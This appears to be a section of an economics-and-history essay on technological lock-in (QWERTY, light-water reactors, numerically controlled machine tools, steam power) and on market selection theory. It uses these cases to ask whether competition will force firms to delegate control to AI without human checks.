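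David attributes the lock-in to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted the layout that most typists knew. He named three conditions for lock-in. The first is technical interrelatedness, because a typist's training has to match the machine. The second is economies of scale, because a system costs its users less as it spreads. The third is the "quasi-irreversibility" of learning to type. Makers could alter a keyboard more cheaply than typists could retrain, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

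So far, the story shows only that people settled on one keyboard among several. To show that they settled on a bad one, David had to compare it with a better one, and he chose the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He reported US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard worked so much faster that the gain repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

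The Navy's ten-day figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of David's account. He argued that employers had little reason to pay for training that a typist could take to another firm. But an employer who recovered the cost in ten days would profit even from a typist who left after a month. A large office also would not need other firms to switch, since it could buy its own Dvorak machines. Either thousands of employers overlooked an easy gain for decades, or the gain was much smaller than the Navy thought.

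### The attack on the keyboard story

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak and concluded that Dvorak probably offered no gain. They had difficulty obtaining the Navy's report, which writers had often mentioned without citing it properly. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, gives a sympathetic account of what they found in it.

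The Navy ran the trials in two parts in 1944, and the comparison with typists retrained on QWERTY was unfair. The testers measured the Dvorak group on its first and last days but averaged the QWERTY group's first four days and last four days, which made the QWERTY group's improvement look smaller. Liebowitz and Margolis also suspected that Dvorak had helped run the trials. He was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, owned the patent, and had received at least $130,000 from the Carnegie Commission for Education for earlier studies. His 1936 book compared students of different ages and abilities in separate experiments, without a control group.

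In 1956 Earle Strong ran a more careful trial for the General Services Administration, the agency that buys equipment for the US government. He found that retraining typists on Dvorak was no better than training them further on QWERTY, and that an employer would never recover the cost. Later ergonomic studies, by people with less at stake, found no clear advantage for Dvorak either. One possible reason is that typing speed depends more on the brain than on how far the fingers travel.

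This evidence is enough to reject David's claim that the industry standardised on "the wrong system", at least if Dvorak is taken to be the right one. It does not show that QWERTY was the only layout that could have won. If several keyboards are about equally fast, speed cannot explain why one became universal, but the early history David describes still might. Liebowitz and Margolis give more credit to competition, noting that rival makers competed hard over keyboards and that Remington's champion, Frank McGurrin, won typing contests on QWERTY in the 1880s. Those contests are hard to interpret because few of the contestants could touch-type and their training varied. A constructivist can argue that people could have had a different keyboard without showing that QWERTY was a mistake.

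Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up laboratory markets in 2009 to test whether participants would stay with an inferior product, and found no case of it. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their conclusion that the danger of lock-in is more a product of theorists' imagination than a feature of real markets. The result counts against the idea that lock-in is common when people can see which product is better. It is weaker evidence about typists or engineers with years of training, because participants can't build up that kind of investment during an experiment.

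### Three degrees of path dependence

The quarrel was partly political. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) observed that the strong version of path dependence implies that markets cannot be trusted. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argued that economists had made this version look plausible by mixing it with weaker ones, and they distinguished three degrees of path dependence.

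In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A boy who happens to part his hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it. In second-degree path dependence, people make a sensible choice given what they know, but later discover that an alternative was better. In third-degree path dependence, people could have known about a better option and had a practical way of getting it, but still ended up with the worse one. Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third degree as a market failure, and they think it requires very unusual conditions.

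They used Arthur's table to explain why. If the adopters know the figures and expect to number more than 30, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows the figures, choosing A is bad luck rather than an avoidable error. Lock-in is avoidable only if somebody knows that B is better but fails to profit from knowing it. The owner of B could sell it at a loss to the first users and recover the money from later ones, much as a landowner might offer cheap leases to the first firms in a new business district. Arthur excluded such owners by assuming that both technologies were open to everyone and that nobody set their prices.

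Home video recorders are their main historical example. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977 RCA began selling recorders in the rival VHS format, whose larger cassette held more tape. They could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Sony's early lead did not protect it from a product that buyers preferred. W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute illustrates his theory with Facebook and Myspace, but that example raises a similar difficulty, since Myspace was the larger site first.

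Liebowitz and Margolis are persuasive about products with owners and well-informed buyers, but they define avoidable error very strictly. If the cost of organising a switch exceeds the benefit, they count the existing arrangement as efficient, however much its users regret it. That may be the right test for deciding whether to blame the market, but people who adopt a system that later proves dangerous are just as stuck with it when nobody could have foreseen the danger.

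### Reactors and submarines

Nuclear power is a case with higher stakes than keyboards. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed more likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that light water won because the US Navy chose it for submarine propulsion and paid for its early development. When a market for civilian power stations appeared, light water had a long head start, and by the time other designs were ready it was too well established to displace.

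In this case, military rivalry helped decide the design of civilian reactors through a requirement that was irrelevant to civilian use. A submarine reactor has to fit inside a hull, while a power company has plenty of room. Cold War competition may have left the United States little choice about building nuclear submarines, but power companies had no comparable reason to prefer the submarine's type of reactor, apart from the experience engineers had already gained with it.

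It is harder to say whether light water was the worse choice. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) claims that light water blocked safer and cheaper alternatives. But engineers never developed those alternatives to a comparable degree, so their advantages are partly estimates of what might have been achieved. Britain built gas-cooled stations for decades, though the second generation suffered long delays. Canada developed heavy-water reactors. Governments willing to pay could therefore resist the dominant design for a long time, and some countries refused nuclear power altogether.

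Liebowitz and Margolis summarise a later model in which Cowan studied technologies whose merits nobody knows in advance. Each trial improves a technology and reveals more about how good it is. A better technology that does badly in its first few trials may never get another. A central planner might pay for more trials because everyone would learn from them, but a private adopter has little reason to pay to inform others.

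### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power systems, used the term "technological momentum" for the tendency of mature systems to resist change. He meant it as a middle position between determinism and constructivism. People can shape a technical system fairly easily while it is young. As it grows, it acquires factories, trained staff, regulations and people whose careers depend on it, and it comes to shape society more than society shapes it.

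One of his examples was the German chemical company BASF. Its engineers had learned to make ammonia at high pressure, and the First World War created an enormous demand for it. After the war the company needed a use for its skills and equipment, so it applied similar methods to making methanol and then petrol from coal. BASF's existing strengths influenced which problems its engineers tried to solve next.

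Momentum involves more than the payoffs in Arthur's model. His adopters stay with A because it gives them a higher payoff, so a large enough subsidy will make them switch. In Hughes's account, people may also defend a system because they would lose jobs, influence or the value of their expertise if it were abandoned. Understanding Society attributes the persistence of light-water reactors to a similar mixture of commercial, institutional and regulatory causes; a cheaper reactor would still need a regulator who knew how to license it.

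### Early delegation to AI

Someone can accept all of this and still believe that competition will force firms to delegate control to AI. But if most firms eventually let AI systems act without human checks, that will not prove that unchecked systems were better to begin with, even commercially. They may have become better because firms adopted them first and developers then improved them for that use. If part of the advantage of delegation comes from adoption, systems with human checks might have gained that part instead, which weakens the premise that delegation gives a large advantage.

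However, lock-in strengthens the premise that rivals cannot change the rules in time. Kulveit and colleagues expect managers to stop training people for tasks they expect to automate, which would reproduce the conditions David described. Typewriter makers adapted their machines to typists because retraining people cost more than changing the machines. An AI system that reads letters and forms written for human staff also adapts to people. But once an insurer has dismissed its experienced claims assessors, bringing people back becomes expensive, and managers will design procedures that don't include them. A rule requiring human checks would be cheap to follow while the assessors were still employed, but very expensive ten years later. This could happen without fierce rivalry, and even if firms that refused to automate stayed in business.

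How likely lock-in is depends on whether increasing returns favour unchecked AI in particular. Two insurers may buy the same model from the same developer, one to draft decisions for its staff and the other to settle claims alone. Any improvement in the model helps both, so it gives a third insurer no reason to prefer one arrangement over the other. General progress in AI therefore does not by itself create lock-in to delegation. Lock-in would require gains specific to removing people, such as those from software that lets companies' AI systems deal with each other too fast for anyone to follow. Human checking could also have increasing returns if wider use led to better review tools and more trained reviewers.

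Liebowitz and Margolis describe a remedy in which a technology's owner subsidises its first users. Nobody owns the practice of human checking, so this remedy is mostly unavailable, though companies that sell review tools could provide some of the subsidy. Arthur suggested that a central authority might pay to explore promising technologies that few people were using. A government could do this for AI by buying systems with human checks for its own offices while systems with and without checks are still closely matched. The US Navy did much the same for light-water reactors, without meaning to choose a reactor for the world's power stations.

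## Was factory automation chosen for profit or for control over workers?

In the 1950s the US Air Force influenced the design of the machines that cut metal in American factories, much as the US Navy's choice of a submarine reactor influenced the design of civilian power stations. In *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984, the historian David Noble (2011) argued that engineers had two workable ways to automate these machines, and that managers preferred the one that took decisions away from skilled workers. He thought the other might well have suited most factories better. If he was right, a technology can take over a competitive industry for reasons that have little to do with how well it competes.

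### Recording a machinist or replacing one

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal parts to shape. Before automation, a skilled machinist read the drawing and guided the cutter with cranks, levers and handles. Car factories could afford automatic machines that made one part for years, but most machine tools produced small batches of many different parts. An automatic version therefore had to switch easily between parts. Engineers could do this by putting the instructions on a tape and changing the tape, but getting the instructions onto the tape was harder.

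With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a device recorded the machine's movements on tape. The machine then played back the tape, repeating the movements to cut identical parts. Noble compares the method to a player piano, whose paper roll preserves a pianist's performance. Each new type of part needed a new recording, so factories still needed skilled machinists, though fewer of them.

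Numerical control did not require a machinist to make the part first. A programmer worked from the drawing, described the part mathematically, calculated the path of the cutter and broke it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. The programmer had to foresee every step, and someone then had to test the tape on the machine and correct the mistakes. However, the machine could move along as many as five axes at once and cut shapes that no machinist could. This was valuable for aircraft but mattered much less elsewhere, since by Noble's estimate human machinists could already handle more than 90% of metalworking jobs.

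### General Electric's recorder

Two engineers at General Electric (GE), Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, demonstrated a record-playback system at Schenectady, New York, in 1947. Labor relations at the plant were bad. Its 15,000 union members had joined a national strike against GE in January 1946 and won a raise of 18.5 cents an hour in March. GE's president summed up America's problems that year as "Russia abroad, labor at home." The company adopted a tougher approach to bargaining, and workers repeatedly walked out over faster machine speeds. Holmes and his colleagues did all the machining for their recordings themselves and did not tell the union about the project.

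The system repeated a machinist's movements to within a thousandth of an inch, but it hardly sold. Some thirty years later, Noble asked the people involved why, and several of their answers were technical or commercial. The equipment contained about 200 electronic tubes, which made it look too complicated for a workshop. Recording and playback each introduced small errors. GE offered the system only to companies that built machine tools, so the small workshops that might have wanted it never heard of it.

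Other answers were about control. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, said that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds, cuts and output, while numerical control put management in charge, and asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?" Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer on the project, recalled that managers liked being able to write down what they wanted and have it done without an argument.

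These recollections are Noble's most direct evidence about motives, and they are hard to dismiss because the speakers had no obvious reason to invent them. But they come mainly from engineers and sales staff recalling, decades later, what customers and superiors had thought. They show that control was part of the attraction, but not how large a part.

### What the Air Force paid for

Numerical control had a much richer sponsor, the Air Force. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, persuaded it to fund the technology in 1949, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working milling machine in 1952. Manufacturers showed little interest in spending their own money on it. In 1955 Air Force officials rewrote the specifications of a programme for stockpiling machine tools so that it would buy numerical control instead. They ordered 63 new machines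 and the conversion of 42 old ones, when only three such systems existed. The Air Force installed the machines in its contractors' factories and paid the contractors to learn to use them. According to Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the military spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959.

Thomas Edwards, who monitored the MIT project for the Air Force, argued in 1951 that recording movements for playback would be a much cheaper way to control most machine tools because it required no high-speed computer. His superiors had already invested in MIT's digital methods, and Edwards eventually left in frustration. GE sold a record-playback control for a milling machine at the aircraft maker Lockheed, but the control ended up running on computer-made tapes.

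The Air Force also wanted tapes that would run in any contractor's plant, so that production could move quickly in a war. It therefore backed a common programming language, APT. The language could describe movement along five axes, but it required a large computer and, at first, professional mathematicians. Aircraft companies could charge much of this expense to the government, but an ordinary workshop could not. According to Noble, fewer than 1% of American machine tools were numerically controlled in 1973. Shops with fewer than 100 employees made up 83% of the metalworking industry but owned only 22% of the numerically controlled machines.

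### Had the market tested it?

Noble concluded from this history that existing technologies have rarely if ever faced "the rigorous tests of any disciplined 'natural selection.'" People tend to assume, he wrote, that engineers select what works, businesses select what is profitable, and the market ruins any business that selects badly. He thought all these filters unreliable. Engineers follow their enthusiasms and their sponsors' specifications. Managers who want a machine can usually produce figures to justify it, and a monopoly or a government can protect a favoured technology from the market.

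This describes 1955 well, because the Air Force placed its order before the machines could be tested in a market. It is less convincing about later events. Japanese and West German firms designed cheaper, simpler machines for ordinary commercial customers. In 1973 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc alone made more numerically controlled machines for that market than all American builders combined, and by 1978 the United States was importing more machine tools than it exported. The expensive American version did lose out to competition, but only after about twenty years.

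But the foreign machines that sold so well were also numerically controlled, though their makers did not depend on the US Air Force. Several American firms still offered record-playback into the 1960s, but it never became popular. Two of them, Gisholt and Warner & Swasey, lacked the money to develop and service their systems properly, so record-playback still did not get a fair trial. For decades, however, it remained the usual way to program robots. If managers had rejected it simply because it relied on workers' skill, they should have rejected it there too. Perhaps workers gained little bargaining power from teaching a robot that then repeated one task for months.

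### Profit through control

According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, most academic reviews of Noble's book were favourable, but the labour historian David Brody attacked it in *Science*. Brody agreed with Noble that control of the shop floor mattered, but he thought Noble's dogmatism harmed the argument and pointed out that the military and industry wanted different things.

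The Air Force's role weakens the argument about managers' motives. The Air Force wanted complicated wings and interchangeable tapes, and it could want both without caring who set the speed of a lathe. Its $62 million therefore explains a good deal about why numerical control won, but it is not evidence that managers chose the technology to control their workers. A company could buy the same machine because the government was paying.

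Merritt Roe Smith, a historian of technology, admired the research but complained that Noble neglected economic explanations in favour of social and political ones. The complaint fits the book's emphasis better than it fits all of Noble's writing. In his 1979 essay, Noble conceded that numerical control could make parts that record-playback could not. It could also save more on the templates and fixtures that guided cutters and held parts in place, and on the wages of the people who made them.

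The harder economic objection is that controlling workers may be a way to make money. Machinists often limited their output, partly because they feared that fast work would lead to lower piece rates or layoffs. Bethlehem Steel complained to GE that its operators would finish only a fixed number of steel rolls a day, perhaps eight. An owner who buys a machine to break that limit may be thinking only of profit.

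Noble anticipated the objection that control is only a form of cost-cutting, and rejected it. If that were so, he replied, a better machine would be no different from a gun in the hands of a company agent sent to break a union, since both raise profits. They do differ, because a better machine gets more output from the same effort, while the gun frightens people into working harder. But this difference doesn't help much against competitive determinism, because a firm that cuts its costs by intimidating workers can undercut a gentler rival just as easily as one with better machines can. To show that competition left managers a choice, Noble needed cases in which they gave up profit for control, or gave up control and stayed in business.

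### On the shop floor at Lynn

He looked for such cases at GE's aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts. The company assumed that anyone could push the buttons on a numerically controlled lathe, and paid the operators of these lathes two grades below those who ran conventional ones. The operators disagreed, and a 28-day plant-wide strike in January and February 1965 won them the higher rate.

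GE then judged performance by the share of working time a machine ran under tape control, with a target of 80%. This measure suited the work badly because castings varied, tools wore down and programs contained mistakes, so operators often had to interrupt the tape to make a good part. If they stepped in, supervisors accused them of slowing production. Some responded, "If you treat us like button-pushers, we'll work like button-pushers," and stopped correcting problems they could see coming. Scrap increased, and the area with the most advanced equipment became the bottleneck in engine production.

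Workers and managers also kept fighting over machine speed after tape control was introduced. Noble reports that at the Cleveland plant of TRW, another manufacturer, operators on every shift turned the speed dials down to 80% of the programmed rate. Managers responded by programming the machines at 120%.

By 1968 GE had 52 of these machines at Lynn, worth over $5 million, and was not getting enough out of them. It set up a Pilot Program in which 21 operators ran seven lathes without a foreman. They corrected tapes, inspected parts, organised their own breaks and received a 10% bonus. According to Noble's essay, morale improved, and staff turnover, absences and scrap fell. But GE ended the programme in 1975.

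The two sides explained the decision differently. The company said the union wanted to extend the programme to other areas and plants, and that extending the bonus with it would cost too much. A union official who had taken part said GE was losing control of its workforce. Noble sided with the union and believed the programme had paid for itself. But the bonus was a real expense, and GE said the programme had missed its goals, so the case doesn't separate profit from control as clearly as he wanted.

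A dog-food factory in Topeka, Kansas, is better evidence. Its owner, General Foods, replaced foremen with teams of workers who made many decisions, including whom to hire. Noble reports that over four years unit costs fell by 5% and the company saved $1 million a year. The company ended the scheme anyway, and *Business Week* attributed the decision to managers and staff who felt their own positions were threatened. If that account is right, they gave up savings to protect their authority, and competition was not strong enough to prevent it.

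### Small shops and smaller computers

Small family workshops bought numerically controlled machines, though they should have had little use for them if the main purpose was to control skilled workers. B. Kuttner, president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, made roughly this point in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in December 1984. Most firms in the tool-and-die trade, which makes moulds and cutting equipment for other manufacturers, had fewer than ten employees. Kuttner argued that they bought the machines as a practical way to make batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. He had never seen the switch to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge, and he thought programming gave machinists more skilled work, since they now planned the cuts as well as making them.

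Kuttner also cited a trade association's estimate that 90% of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, which make parts to order. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book for the magazine, replied by citing a 1983 survey in which 60% of the machines were in plants with more than 100 employees. Kuttner seems to have been wrong about the numbers, but Fallows agreed that small shops were gaining. Smaller plants had about 40% of the machines in 1983, compared with Noble's figure of 22% for 1973. They also had about 40% of all machine tools, so by then numerical control was no more concentrated in large plants than machine tools in general.

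This supports the market explanation for the 1980s, when the machines were cheaper and small firms were buying them without Air Force money. It is much weaker evidence about the 1950s, when the machines were cruder and more expensive and the government was paying for one of the options. By the 1980s, thirty years of investment had gone into improving numerical control and almost none into record-playback, so nobody can now tell how the two would have compared if both had been funded.

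Cheaper computers also changed who could write the programs. By the late 1970s manufacturers were building small computers into the machines, so that operators could correct programs on the spot. Noble compared how two factories used them. At Lynn, GE did not allow operators to edit programs and often locked the controls. If a program failed during the night shift, the machine might stand idle until the programmers came back in the morning. A state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, used the same types of machine to make similar products. Operators there learned programming and routinely rewrote the tapes to suit themselves. A programmer checked each new version before it went into the library.

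The Norwegian metalworkers' union was strong and had commissioned its own research on computers in the early 1970s. The Kongsberg workers had a "data shop steward" who studied each new system for features that might be used to monitor them. Noble makes a good case that the difference between the two factories came from the workers' bargaining power, since the machines were much the same. Kongsberg's state ownership may also have helped, and it makes the factory a weaker test of whether its methods could survive tough competition. But the comparison also counts against part of Noble's argument, because if the same machine can serve either arrangement, choosing numerical control over record-playback did not by itself settle who would control the work.

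The evidence suggests that military needs and funding did most to make numerical control the standard form of automation in the United States. Cheap computing later made it a good buy for small shops. The terms on which workers used it, including pay and the right to change a program, depended much more on their bargaining power.

### The first factories

The economist Stephen Marglin had made a similar argument about the origins of the factory. Before factories, merchants delivered wool or cotton to families who spun and wove it at home. The families chose their own hours, and some kept part of the material. In *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974), Marglin argued that factories first succeeded because they let employers supervise this work, not because they had better technology. His best evidence was that some early factory owners used the same kinds of hand-operated equipment that people had at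 home. If the equipment was no better, the gain must have come from something else, plausibly discipline.

Marglin also questioned Adam Smith's account of pin-making, in which workers produce far more if each specialises in one step. He argued that workers could avoid wasting time between tasks without specialising permanently, by spending a whole day on one step and the next day on another. He thought employers kept the steps separate so that no worker could make a complete product and sell it without them.

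The economic historian David Landes replied in *What Do Bosses Really Do?* (1986) that employers had long wanted to supervise their workers more closely, but workshops full of hand workers generally could not compete with cheap labour in cottages. Factories became widespread only when powered machines gave them a decisive cost advantage. This timing supports Landes's explanation of why factories displaced home production on a large scale, though Marglin's hand-powered factories still show that supervision was sometimes profitable without new machines. Marglin and Landes disagree about why the factory was cheaper, but in both accounts families working at home lost to a cheaper competitor, and they had no more power to refuse it if Marglin is right.

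### Water and steam

In *Fossil Capital* (2016), Andreas Malm, a scholar of human ecology, made a related argument about steam power. British cotton manufacturers moved from water to steam in the second quarter of the nineteenth century, although he argues that water was still plentiful and cheaper. A water mill had to stand beside a suitable river, often far from any town, so its owner had to attract workers and build houses for them. A steam engine could run in a town, where workers were easy to hire and replace. New limits on working hours also hurt the owners of water mills, who had made up for dry spells by running the mills longer when the river rose. Large reservoirs might have provided steadier power, but rival owners would have had to share the water and the cost.

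One answer from economic history is that mill owners cared about the total cost of making cloth, which included cottages, roads and idle days as well as power. Towns also offered mechanics, suppliers and buyers. In *Steam Power and British Industrialization to 1860* (1978), G. N. von Tunzelmann had already explained much of steam's slow spread by comparing costs, which changed as engines improved and varied with the local price of coal. Malm's claim that water was plentiful is also weaker for the cotton region around Manchester, where it matters most. In *Limited Waterpower Contributed to Rise of Steam Power in British "Cottonopolis"*, Jonell and colleagues (2024) found that shortages of water power there helped the move to steam.

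These answers weaken the claim that mill owners adopted steam despite its cost, but they don't refute Malm's point about labour. Easily replaced workers lowered an owner's costs because they had little power. The price of steam-made cloth therefore depended partly on the law and on the weakness of unions. By limiting working hours, Parliament had already changed what each kind of mill cost to run.

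### Who chooses the direction of automation?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a version of this argument that does not require managers to sacrifice profit. They argue that businesses can often make money by developing technology in more than one direction. Some machines take over workers' tasks, while others create new tasks or make workers better at the ones they have. The kind a society gets depends on who has the power to choose and what those people believe technology is for. British textile machinery raised output for decades before ordinary workers' wages rose much. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the later improvement partly to new kinds of work and partly to unions and a wider right to vote.

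They are especially critical of what they call "so-so automation", which replaces workers but adds little to productivity. Self-service checkouts, for example, mostly transfer the cashier's work to the customer. Managers may favour such machines because they want to manage fewer employees, or because governments tax wages more heavily than equipment.

Competition makes this argument harder to act on. If a self-service checkout saves a supermarket even 1% of its costs, a rival with thin profit margins may have to install it too. Firms can therefore face considerable pressure to adopt a machine that brings society only a tiny gain. A tax or a law that applies to every firm can relieve that pressure by changing which machine is cheaper.

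Acemoglu, Johnson and the economist David Autor apply the argument to AI in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They want developers to build more systems that make human expertise more valuable, for example by helping workers do tasks they couldn't do before, and argue that the market alone will produce too few. Their work and Noble's both suggest that firms may delegate control to AI for reasons other than competition. Managers may remove a human check because they dislike depending on the people who perform it, or because software companies have mostly built products that leave out such checks. So, as with lock-in, widespread delegation would not prove that competition required it. Some firms may even delegate so much that they hurt their profits, just as GE hurt its own by treating its operators as button-pushers.

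Power can also shift as the technology spreads. The operators at Lynn won their strike because GE could not make engine parts without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of dependence on workers, which would make strikes much less effective. If they are right, workers will find it easiest to win a say in how their employers use AI while those employers still need them.

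## Does competition eliminate those who do not adopt?

General Foods gave up savings of $1 million a year at its dog-food factory in Topeka, and competition did not prevent it. The claim about AI assumes much stronger competitive pressure, under which firms that keep people in control either lose to firms that delegate to AI or end up copying them. Economists have argued since the 1950s about how reliably and how quickly markets remove badly run firms. Sociologists have studied how firms copy each other and found that much of the copying has little to do with which firms are succeeding.

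### Survival without foresight

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) argued that economists could predict how an industry would change without assuming that its managers knew what they were doing. Managers cannot set out to maximise profit, because they cannot know in advance which action will earn the most. But the firms that survive are the ones that make money, whatever the reasons for their decisions. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they chose at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Before long, the only people still driving would be on that road, and they might look wise even though they had just been lucky.

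Another of his examples closely resembles automation. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour and more machinery now have lower costs than the others, so they are more likely to survive. After a while the average firm uses less labour, even if no manager decided to replace a worker. This kind of argument requires only that a few firms try delegation and do better, whether or not managers want AI or understand it.

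Alchian claimed only that a firm must make a profit against its actual competitors to survive. It need not match an ideal competitor. If every insurer keeps a human check on claims, the check puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage. He also warned against treating long survival as proof of skill, citing an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins once a second, eight hours a day, with each pair stopping once both players had won the same number of tosses, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

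Milton Friedman made a bolder claim in 1953. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his argument that natural selection "helps to validate" the assumption that firms maximise profit, because firms that behave otherwise tend to lose the resources they need to continue. Economists could then treat the survivors as if they were maximisers. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) points out that Alchian expected only relatively better firms to survive, whereas Friedman expected the best. If unchecked AI systems take over an industry, Friedman's version implies that they were the most profitable arrangement possible, while Alchian's implies only that they were more profitable than the alternatives firms had tried, which might not include a well-designed human check.

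### What selection requires

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, the economist Sidney Winter (1964) asked what would have to be true for Friedman's conclusion to follow. His models showed that it depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned, as Winter (2016) recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*.

Competition can select between practices only if firms stick to them. If an insurer removes its human reviewers one year and rehires them the next, its success or failure reveals little about either policy. Winter therefore distinguished the rules a firm follows from the actions it takes. Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization* describes the model, in which firms have different rules for setting prices and output. Firms that make profits reinvest them and grow, while those that make losses shrink, until the remaining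 firms earn just enough to stay the same size. The survivors need not all be profit maximisers. If one firm calculates the most profitable price and another simply adds 20% to its costs, but both arrive at the same price, neither gains an advantage from its rule. The rules produce different results only when conditions change, and the new conditions must last long enough to ruin the firm with the worse rule.

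A profitable firm also displaces others only if it expands, and its owners may prefer to take the money out. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which owners who want the highest expected profit withdraw cash once the firm's reserves reach a certain level. A long enough run of losses can then bankrupt the firm, so the most profitable policy is not the one that gives the firm the best chance of survival. Tokumaru reports a simulation by Ulrich Witt in which profit-maximising firms earned the most but survived less well than firms that followed simpler rules, because they kept too little spare capacity to cope with unexpected changes in demand. An insurer that dismisses its last claims assessors would lose a similar margin of safety, since nobody could take over if the AI system failed.

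The environment must also change slowly enough for selection to keep up. Edith Penrose objected to Alchian in 1952 that firms try to change their environment as well as adapt to it, so economists can rarely predict which of them will survive. Successful firms can also change their environment by growing, for example when their demand for materials raises the price. Richard Nelson and Winter accepted in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that the most profitable firms tend to drive out others, but noted that the most profitable rules may depend on the state of the market. Blume and Easley later showed that, for this reason, inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones. This dependence could also stop delegation from spreading to every firm. An insurer with human assessors might struggle while a hundred insurers have them, but prosper as the only one left for customers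 who want to speak to a person.

The requirement for slow change is especially hard to meet with AI. An insurer that lost money on an unchecked system in 2024 learned little about the systems of 2026. But a policy of removing reviewers can outlast any one AI model, so a market could still select for that policy.

These objections weaken Friedman's argument more than Alchian's. The claim about AI requires only that firms with human checks cannot survive competition from firms without them, not that delegation is the best possible arrangement. Winter and his successors showed that a cheaper method can fail to take over, but not that it usually fails. A supporter of competitive determinism can accept all their models and reply that a large enough advantage will overcome such obstacles. We can partly calculate how large that advantage must be.

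### How long elimination takes

Suppose firms that adopt a practice grow faster than other firms by s per year, where s = 0.02 means about two percentage points. After t years, the ratio of adopters' sales to everyone else's has grown by a factor of e^(st), where e is about 2.718. If adopters start with 1% of the market, the ratio is 1 to 99, so it must grow by a factor of 99 for them to reach half the market. That takes about 4.6/s years, because the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6.

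| Growth advantage (s) | Years from 1% to 10% of the market | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 120 | 230 | 340 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Even a big difference in profit can produce an advantage of only 0.02. Suppose adopters earn 10% a year on their capital, other firms earn 5%, and all of them reinvest 40% of their profits. Adopters then grow by 4% a year and the others by 2%. Although adopters earn twice the return, they would need about 230 years to win half the market by reinvestment alone, and few companies or technologies last that long.

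At the other extreme, s = 0.5 means that adopters' sales grow by 65% a year relative to everyone else's. A firm that reinvested 40% of its profits would have to earn more than its entire capital every year to grow this fast. In practice, such growth needs money from outside investors, who decide what to fund based on the profits they expect. Blume and Easley note that investors with mistaken expectations may finance the wrong firms, whose survival then depends on how long their investors' money lasts.

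AI may spread faster than this calculation, modelled on factories, implies. A software company can serve a million more customers without building a plant, and trained systems are cheap to copy. Once adopters have enough capacity to supply most of the market, they can also ruin their rivals in a few years by pricing below those rivals' costs. But an insurer still needs licences and financial reserves to take on more customers, and an adopter with 1% of the market has little reason to cut prices when it can already sell all it can handle.

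The claim that delegation gives a very large advantage should therefore be easy to check. If s is 0.5, the difference in growth between firms that delegate and similar firms that don't will be obvious within two or three years. If nobody can find a difference, either the advantage is much smaller or something is preventing it from turning into growth. In both cases, firms that don't delegate have more time than the claim implies.

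For delegation, s depends only on the gain from removing the human check. An insurer might have yearly revenue equal to its capital, and reviewers who cost 2% of revenue and catch mistakes that would have cost 1%. Removing the reviewers raises its profit by 1% of revenue. If it reinvests 40% of that gain, s is 0.004, and insurers without reviewers would need more than 1,100 years to grow from 1% to half the market. Price cuts or copying could shorten this time enormously, so it is not a forecast, but the example shows how weak selection can be when two methods' profit margins differ by one percentage point.

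The pressure on holdouts also grows as adopters gain market share. In a market of constant size with s = 0.5, holdouts lose only 0.5% of their sales a year when adopters have 1% of the market, but 25% a year when adopters have half. Starting from 1%, adopters would still have only about 11% after five years. A firm could therefore keep its reviewers for several years while losing few sales, and a regulator would have those years to act before most of the industry depended on delegation. The danger is that firms and regulators would expect the pressure to stay as mild as it was at first.

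### Half as productive and still open

The evidence on firms suggests that selection works, but slowly and against many other influences. Chad Syverson (2010) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces almost twice as much as a plant at the 10th from the same measured inputs (the average ratio is 1.92). In China and India, the average ratio within such industries is above five.

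The gaps between plants also last, with 60% to 80% of a plant's lead or lag remaining after a year. If it kept fading at that rate, between 8% and 33% would remain after five years. An industry can therefore always have a group of weak plants, even though individual plants keep joining and leaving that group. Fading leads also count against the simple arithmetic of selection, which assumes that adopters keep the same advantage until they win the market. However, measurement errors may exaggerate the fading, because a plant whose output is overstated one year will seem to fall back the next.

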